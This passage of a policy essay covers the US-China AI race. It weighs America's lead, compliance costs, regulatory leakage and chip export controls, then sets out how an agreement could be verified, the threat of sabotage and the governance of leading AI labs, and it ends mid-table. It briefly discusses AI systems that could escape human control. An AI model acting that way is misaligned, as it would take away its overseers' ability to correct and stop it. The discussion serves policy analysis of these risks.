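Converting scores into months is also tricky. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rises by 14 points a year, so the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models should equal almost seven months. Epoch's direct estimate is four months, probably because the best score rises in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimated lag depends on whether a lagging model is compared with the leading model that scores just above it or just below it. Fitting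 a trend line to each group avoids that choice but can hide a sudden change.

Open-weight models limit what any country can achieve alone, because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights. If American law kept a dangerous ability out of closed models, people might still be able to get it from an open one within months.

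Abiri was therefore right that the lead is a matter of months. But it hasn't disappeared, and it has been fairly steady on the tests most relevant to powerful AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. In remarks quoted by 80,000 Hours, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A short lead makes deregulation less rewarding, but a shorter delay would also be enough to lose that lead.

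Nobody seems to know how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead of China before slowing down. None had a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice they always want a larger lead. If so, "get ahead first" can justify postponing regulation indefinitely.

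### How much do rules slow developers?

Complying with rules takes money and time, and a frontier developer can spare the money more easily than the time. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. A hypothetical extra $100 million for compliance would be about 0.01% of that.

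Fixed costs burden small companies much more than large ones. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Similar AI rules could strengthen the largest American developers against their domestic competitors, as Le Pogam feared, without helping China.

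Slow reviews could use up the American lead. Abiri praises the US Food and Drug Administration for cutting its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and takes this as evidence that clear procedures can speed up a regulated industry. But a 9.9-month review of each frontier model would still last longer than the entire lead. A review before public release would harm that lead less than a review before training, because the developer could keep working on the next model while it waited.

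Amodei has proposed a 60-to-90-day wait, which would use up a third to a half of a six-and-a-half-month lead if all progress stopped during it. Other work would continue, but the wait would apply to each much more capable model, so the delays could add up.

Much of Abiri's other evidence that rules don't slow innovation is weaker than he suggests:

- The UK's financial regulator lets companies test new products under its supervision. Those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others. Companies that apply, win a place and finish were probably stronger to begin with.
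- IBM reported that new standards for tracking data cut the time it spent clearing outside data for use by 58%. IBM was describing its own data management, not a safety law.
- In one survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow. They were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which Abiri presents as early evidence about AI regulation.

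These examples show that sensible rules can save time in some industries, but a legislator can't use the examples to estimate how many weeks a dangerous-capability test would add to a frontier model's development.

### China's companies need permission too

China provides more direct evidence. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and content reviews before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for approval, according to research by Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. Most later models got approval within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork the regulator wanted. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

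Sacks overlooked China's own rules when he defended Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. In January 2025 he complained that the order had restrained American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". By then, Chinese companies had needed approval before release for well over a year, and they had still narrowed the gap with American companies in that time.

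China's experience is a limited test of what an American law would do. Its companies could keep training while they waited for approval, and they were following a path American companies had already found. The rules also give priority to political control of what chatbots tell the public. Checking whether a model will criticise the Communist Party doesn't show whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Chinese developers are clearly constrained but may be no more cautious about the dangers that worry American safety researchers.

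Abiri says Beijing keeps its oversight flexible enough not to hold back the country's progress and objects to any international framework that might contain China. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that neither Beijing nor the Trump administration seems willing to slow down.

### Do companies leave when rules get stricter?

Regulatory leakage happens when an activity moves from a country with strict rules to one with lax rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, should be a good place to look for it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that the Act would add overhead to all AI spending, and in 2023 Altman said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days.

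Most of the big AI developers stayed in the EU market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and it had earlier withheld some of its Llama models from Europe because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. European customers lost access to those models, but Meta could still develop and sell them elsewhere, so its competitive position hardly changed.

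Europe's weakness in frontier AI is poor evidence that the Act drives companies away, because Europe was behind long before the Act existed. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who mainly blames shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. The UK has no comprehensive AI law, yet 43% of founders surveyed there said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The organisation that ran the survey pointed to shortages of talent and capital.

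The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure what those duties cost. But the delay shows that competition can also weaken regulation when legislators, fearing that companies will fall behind, relax a rule before any company has left.

Customers can switch to foreign models, just as companies can move abroad. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers, according to El Financiero. The San Francisco start-up Polsia switched most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. Price caused these switches, and regulation would add to them only by making American models more expensive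 or less useful.

Researchers seem less willing to move. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still working at one in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A long American training ban would make the United States less attractive, but a testing requirement would leave most of its advantages in pay and chips intact.

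### How a large market exports its rules

Companies mostly stayed in Europe because moving away wouldn't have exempted them from the AI Act, which applies to models sold in the EU wherever they are trained. A company can avoid the Act only by giving up the European market.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes $500 million a year in Europe. Meeting a European testing rule for all its models would cost $30 million, while keeping a separate version for Europe would cost $80 million, so the developer would follow the rule everywhere. If following it everywhere also cost $200 million in lost sales elsewhere, the developer would make the separate version instead. It would leave Europe only if both options cost more than the market was worth.

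Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules about how a company trains and tests a model, because the same model usually serves the whole world, whereas a single feature is easier to switch off for European users. American states can export rules too, and California has the added advantage of being where several leading developers have their headquarters.

But the Brussels effect only works on developers who need to sell in Europe. It gives Europe little influence over a Chinese military project, or over a model that an American company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one, and these may be the most dangerous cases.

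### What environmental rules can teach

Economists have studied leakage for decades because of a similar worry about pollution. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with weaker ones. The more hopeful Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, is that well-designed rules push companies to innovate and that the gains more than cover the cost of complying.

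Abiri relies on the Porter hypothesis. He cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and a meta-analysis of 58 studies that he reads as confirming that they consistently drive innovation. He also credits California's zero-emission mandate with starting the electric car industry that produced Tesla. But a rule can drive innovation and still cost companies more than they gain, so evidence of innovation doesn't prove the whole hypothesis.

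The comparison with AI fails in several ways. If a pollution rule drives a tenth of production abroad, most of the environmental benefit remains, but a single AI developer that moves abroad might be enough to build the dangerous system. Pollution is often wasted fuel or material, so a company that cuts it can save money, whereas testing whether a model can design a weapon doesn't make the model cheaper to run. Carmakers also had decades to adapt to California's mandate, far longer than any AI company's lead.

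In one respect, AI development should be less likely than manufacturing to move abroad in response to national rules. Frontier training needs enormous data centres full of advanced chips, and the United States has considerable control over where those chips go.

### Does leading make a country safer?

Some of the best arguments for keeping the lead come from people who favour some regulation. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, wants transparency rules, whistleblower protection and independent audits, followed by narrow laws to fix the problems the audits reveal. But he opposes a pause by the United States alone, because he expects the chips, money and talent to move to another country, where voters in democracies would have no control over them.

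Leicht argues that democracies currently control most of the supply chain for advanced AI, and that several private companies compete at the frontier. Development also depends on data centres too large to hide. Elected governments can regulate an industry like that, and he doubts that conditions would be this favourable again. He also thinks politicians would probably pass a domestic pause first and leave the difficult international treaty for later.

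Amodei's argument is more about military power. In his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies. American officials often go further and treat regulation itself as the threat. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

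The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, makes a related argument. It points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. This is a fair warning against trusting a rival's promises. However, the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the secret Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, so whether restraint is dangerous depends on what a rival can do with the weapon.

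Bauschard makes the same point about AI. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it needs to lead in. A country that wants drones needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a good model. A model that scores slightly higher on a test may make no difference on a battlefield, but an attack that the other side's defences couldn't detect would matter a great deal. He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey whichever government builds it first.

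Amodei could reasonably reply that he fears two separate dangers and doesn't know which will occur. Bauschard's warning about Taiwan is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before it did. A bigger lead would then give the United States more time for safety work but also give China more reason to act quickly.

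Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe whatever its rivals do. In the near term, it would leave people more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could lead companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread quickly, the country that rushed would soon face adversaries with the same dangerous tools.

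This is a strong case against abandoning safety rules to gain a few months. It doesn't show that a democracy could safely fall a year behind, which is the outcome that worries Leicht and Amodei. Some rules avoid the trade-off altogether. A law that makes developers protect their models from theft may slow them a little, but it could do much more to slow a rival that depends on stealing or copying their work.

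### Making restraint affordable

Amodei plans to lengthen the lead so that American companies can give up some of it and still be ahead. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a roughly 16-to-one advantage in training compute should put the United States about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about half of that by distilling American models. A 90-day delay would use less than a quarter of the 13 months, so on these figures, stopping distillation would gain more time than the delay would lose.

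Export controls are meant to preserve the advantage in chips. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it eased the rules and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on China's share. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of such chips in the quarter to October, but has stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

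Chinese companies have also been renting advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for five more countries where officials think smuggling is likely: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

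The rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre starts serving Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge the rule's effect. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

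Chip controls achieve little if a rival can steal the finished model, because copying its weights would immediately erase the lead in that model without the thief needing enough chips to train it. Yet according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same November rule removed the only export control written specifically for the weights of advanced models, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. Removing it may matter little in practice, because the government had never enforced it and a thief wouldn't have applied for a licence. But the removal leaves the protection of weights largely to the companies, which can't yet meet RAND's highest security standard.

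The main objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Abiri notes that DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on weaker chips that Nvidia had made to comply with the controls, and that Chinese developers have learned to use computing power efficiently because chips are scarce. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips taking over the domestic market while Beijing lets in only a limited number of H200s. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

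That backlog also weakens the case for selling China more chips. Nvidia argued that sales would keep Chinese customers from turning to domestic suppliers, but Beijing rationed the chips when the United States offered them. Controls since 2022 may have helped persuade Beijing that relying on American suppliers was unsafe, and relaxing the controls now wouldn't necessarily change its mind. The controls will probably leave China with less computing power for the next few years than it would otherwise have, but restraint that has to last a decade can't depend on them so heavily.

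China can impose export controls of its own. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. In its account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen that month, China promised closer cooperation on AI. The United States is trying to slow China's AI development while asking China to help make AI safe, and each new control may make that help harder to get.

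## Can rival governments agree on limits and verify them?

Governments could check some limits on AI fairly well. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, and both are hard to hide. It would be much harder to tell whether a country was secretly using a finished model to build the next one. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about AI incidents, but they hadn't agreed to limit how capable their systems could become.

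No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China the way courts enforce agreements between companies. Each government would therefore have to find out for itself whether the other was complying, and early enough to respond.

### What could an agreement limit?

The most common proposal is a limit on computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police agreements about AI hardware, describes a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible and inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. The threshold can be a total number of calculations, which suits a limit on training runs, or a number of calculations per second, which suits a limit on data centres. Speed is easier to check because inspectors can count chips, but limiting it also restricts harmless work.

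An agreement could also restrict automated AI research, for example by making both countries observe the waiting period that Amodei wants for American companies. This limit is the hardest to check because copies of a model use chips in much the same way whether they are doing research or answering customers. Inspectors would need to see records of the work itself.

Limits on deployment are easy to check when a company sells the model, since anyone can buy access and test it, but very hard to check when an army or the developer uses it privately.

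| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Missing chips and unexplained purchases | Smuggled chips, older stock, and what any chip is doing | Sellers keep their own records, but there is no international register |
| Inspection of chip factories | Production above the declared amount | Secret factories and chips already sold | Not for AI agreements |
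| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips at a known site | Unknown sites, and forbidden work that looks ordinary | Routine at nuclear sites, but not at data centres |
| Monitoring of chip use | Large training runs on declared chips | Small runs, and runs by someone who has tampered with the monitor | Mostly in research |
| Satellite and power data | New buildings, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | The purpose of the work, and small or disguised sites | Yes |
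| Protected whistleblowers | False records, secret projects and private use of a model | Projects with few staff, or staff too frightened to talk | In some places, such as California, but not under any AI treaty |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how countries could monitor and control the supply of AI chips. Companies would record every transfer and storage of chips along the supply chain. Inspectors at chip factories would use cameras, check inventories and interview employees. Members of an agreement could also share a list of countries that need an international licence to buy chips, though this system would be difficult to maintain once a member decided to break it.

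*How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether someone could use ordinary processors or the graphics chips in gaming computers to break an agreement. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be worse than the technical ones. China and the United States would each have to let foreigners into data centres that serve their own governments.

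Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors would continuously monitor chips at declared sites. If a technical body decided that the available methods couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. This would solve the problem of ambiguous work, but it would also shut down a lot of legitimate business whenever the monitoring technology wasn't good enough.

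### How long would a cheat have to stay hidden?

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B when they agree to stop training frontier models. B secretly carries on at half its normal pace, because it can use only some of its chips and researchers. When A finds out, it needs two months to restart its training. B no longer has a reason to hide, so it works at full pace during those two months.

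Suppose A has a six-month lead and needs two months to restart. B gains two months of progress while A restarts, so it must gain the other four in secret to catch up. At half pace, that takes eight months. In general, B must stay hidden for A's lead minus A's restart time, divided by B's secret pace.

| A's lead | B works at full pace in secret | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
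| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

If inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing the project each month, they have an 83% chance of catching it within eight months, but only a 36% chance within two. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify when the more cautious side has a large lead. If A's lead is two months or less, B can catch up even if A notices the project on the first day.

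Slowing development leaves more time to detect cheating than pausing it does. If the agreement let A keep working at a quarter of its normal pace, B would have to keep its work hidden for 18 months instead of eight.

The hardware would be hard to hide for that long. Suppose B needs one training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so finishing in eight months would take about 60,000 of them. With cooling, they would draw about 80 megawatts, roughly as much as 70,000 American homes use.

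B might also be able to break the agreement without a secret building, by using chips it had already declared and telling inspectors that the chips were answering customers' questions. Monitoring what known chips do may therefore matter more than searching for unknown ones.

### Three cases of going first

Earlier technologies offer some evidence about what rivals do when one country holds back before there is an agreement.

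President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, but secretly violated it by expanding its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The American renunciation didn't cause the Soviet programme, which was already decades old, but the treaty provided no inspectors to stop the cheating.

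In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the West couldn't disprove this for years. Much of the proof came from defectors. One of them, the senior Soviet scientist Ken Alibek, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their old sites in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, and they would also have shown Soviet scientists that the Americans weren't cheating, which would have removed one excuse for the programme.

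The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if others did. The United States and Britain kept testing that summer and the Soviet Union resumed in September, but all three had stopped by early November. None of the three tested again for almost three years, though they had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960.

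The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a long series of nuclear tests, including the largest ever conducted. President Eisenhower had already declared that the United States was free to resume testing, so the Soviet Union broke no binding promise. But it must have prepared for months while the moratorium still held. Other countries could detect explosions much more easily than preparations. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if it let countries keep collecting chips.

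In June 1963, President Kennedy said the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from a distance. They couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections an underground ban would need, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, and those tests continued for decades.

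In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, and the European Community made a smaller cut. No international agreement required these cuts, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. By 1986 American producers supported international controls, partly because they feared more domestic rules that wouldn't bind their foreign competitors. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and its members later paid poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.

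Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The United States gave up little by going first in two of these cases. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack without biological ones, and its companies had other ways to make spray cans work. Powerful AI is more like nuclear testing in how much each side values it, and closer to biological weapons in how easily a laboratory can hide its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. But inspectors can count chips, and a country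 that needs 60,000 of them can't make them in a small laboratory the way it could grow a pathogen.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, with little result. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie thinks Washington should still refuse to trade chips for safety promises. If that is the deal Beijing most wants, such a refusal would limit what the talks can achieve.

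Trump and Xi revived the idea of US-China talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks in September, as udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. It took place within that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

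At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

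The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital or power grid in the other, because the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that somebody has to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

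Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Until they do, either side could abandon this statement of intent without the other knowing.

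The governments scheduled the next AI round for 27 November, according to udn. Bessent had said he expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Abiri similarly argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That seems realistic, because each government could enforce such requirements at home without admitting foreign inspectors.

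An agreed slowdown looks much further away. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese officials have welcomed dialogue but want the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported. Chinese experts told the Global Times that American calls for a slowdown were a way to contain China, and they could cite the chip controls that the United States tightened the same month. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

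Military talks have also moved slowly. The US and Chinese militaries were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had revealed after the September summit, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These results are thin, but they don't show that China would refuse a serious offer, because the United States hasn't made one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to beat China could prompt China to start racing. China also has its own reasons to worry about dangerous models. Gulf News reports that China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

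### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested another way to restrain rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a country saw a rival about to dominate the world through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. If every country expects such sabotage, none should try to dominate the world this way. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

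Sabotage could begin with spying and with covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs. If those failed, a country could attack power stations or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce the risk of war by making clear what would provoke each response and by building data centres far from cities.

Governments can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without trusting each other or signing an agreement. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined project, and bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over work that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk an attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as American leaders risked nuclear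 war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of sabotage may therefore be least credible early on, when sabotage would be safest, and leaders may be most tempted to carry it out once the stakes are high enough to start a war.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on knowing what the other side is doing. A country knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it would have to guess from stolen documents and test scores whether a rival was close to dominance. If it guessed wrong, it could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model. It also can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. This kind of deterrence needs much of the same information as a verified agreement, and spies would have to gather it without the other side's help.

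Sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreement. In the earlier example, suppose A could set B back by two months as soon as it discovered B's secret project. B would then have to gain all six months in secret, which would take a year instead of eight months. But intelligence agencies would probably plan the sabotage in secret, and legislators might learn of it only after the other side had retaliated.

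### Would the enforcers become too powerful?

An agreement with real inspections raises a different worry about accountability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a technical body that would choose and update the inspection methods and decide when chips must be switched off. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on those chips, the body would have enormous power over countries whose voters hadn't elected it. A government that gained control of the body could close its rivals' data centres and keep its own running.

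At first, inspectors would have to watch only large data centres, but as training gets more efficient, smaller ones could also produce dangerous models. Suppose the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model falls by two-thirds every year. A project that needs 60,000 chips today would need about 250 in five years, and a university might own that many. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection and entering more buildings, or the agreement would stop working. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but not to a temporary agreement meant to give safety research time to catch up.

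An agreement between the strongest countries could also entrench their power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to build any. If the United States and China froze AI development and controlled the supply of chips, people in other countries might be safer, but they would depend on two governments they couldn't vote out.

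Some of the power to enforce an AI agreement could be divided. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't punish anyone. It reports violations to its member states and the UN Security Council, which decide what to do. An AI agreement could likewise have one body inspect sites and another order shutdowns. It could also require public reports and expire on a fixed date, and national courts could hear complaints from companies. Dividing power this way would weaken enforcement against the United States and China, because each has a veto in the Security Council.

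## Who controls the most capable AI, and how could they escape democratic checks?

A limit on AI works only if the people who control the systems obey it. Eleven people hold most of the shareholder votes at four of the five leading American AI companies. Seven of them founded Anthropic, two founded Google, and the others are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI. At the fifth company, OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the board. Voters chose none of these people, and American law doesn't require any of them to ask an elected official for permission before starting a training run.

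For now, those who control the most capable AI all depend on thousands of employees, just as governments depend on millions of officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Those people can refuse, resign or talk to reporters. Powerful AI could do their work instead and might not refuse.

### Who can dismiss the people in charge?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later, after Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff pressured the board, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to replace him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and its investors' money.

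In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the directors can dismiss Altman. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both are elected, so the agreement is the closest thing to a democratic check inside any of the five companies.

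The nonprofit's control of OpenAI may be a weak check. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) describes the company as only "technically" under the nonprofit's control. At the time of the agreement, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Musk sued to undo the reorganisation, but a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

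The agreement could also change. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify terms that investors disliked.

Anthropic splits control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its November listing, describes two special shares. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven directors. The other share gives the seven co-founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the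 remaining directors. The public can buy ordinary shares but can never outvote the founders with them. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, mostly without voting rights.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their share. If they can't agree, their votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four people can therefore settle most shareholder votes, and if only three founders remained, two could. Founder control starts to end once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, and a 450-day transition follows, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's power has no end date.

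Anthropic's trust has five seats, four of them filled. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When Anthropic set up the trust, it let the trustees choose their own successors.

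The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they could elect directors who would. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together, because employees can vote on certain special matters. An attempt to remove Amodei could therefore end much like the attempt to remove Altman. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors in 2023 that this couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it designed the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

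Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the company can allow this because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from its usual independence rule.

Control is simpler at the other three companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes, which together give them a narrow voting majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Zuckerberg has a clear majority at Meta. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. All three boards can dismiss a chief executive, but the controlling shareholders can replace the boards.

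| Company | Who must be told about a dangerous model | Who inside can object and make it count | Who can stop a training run or release |
|---|---|---|---|
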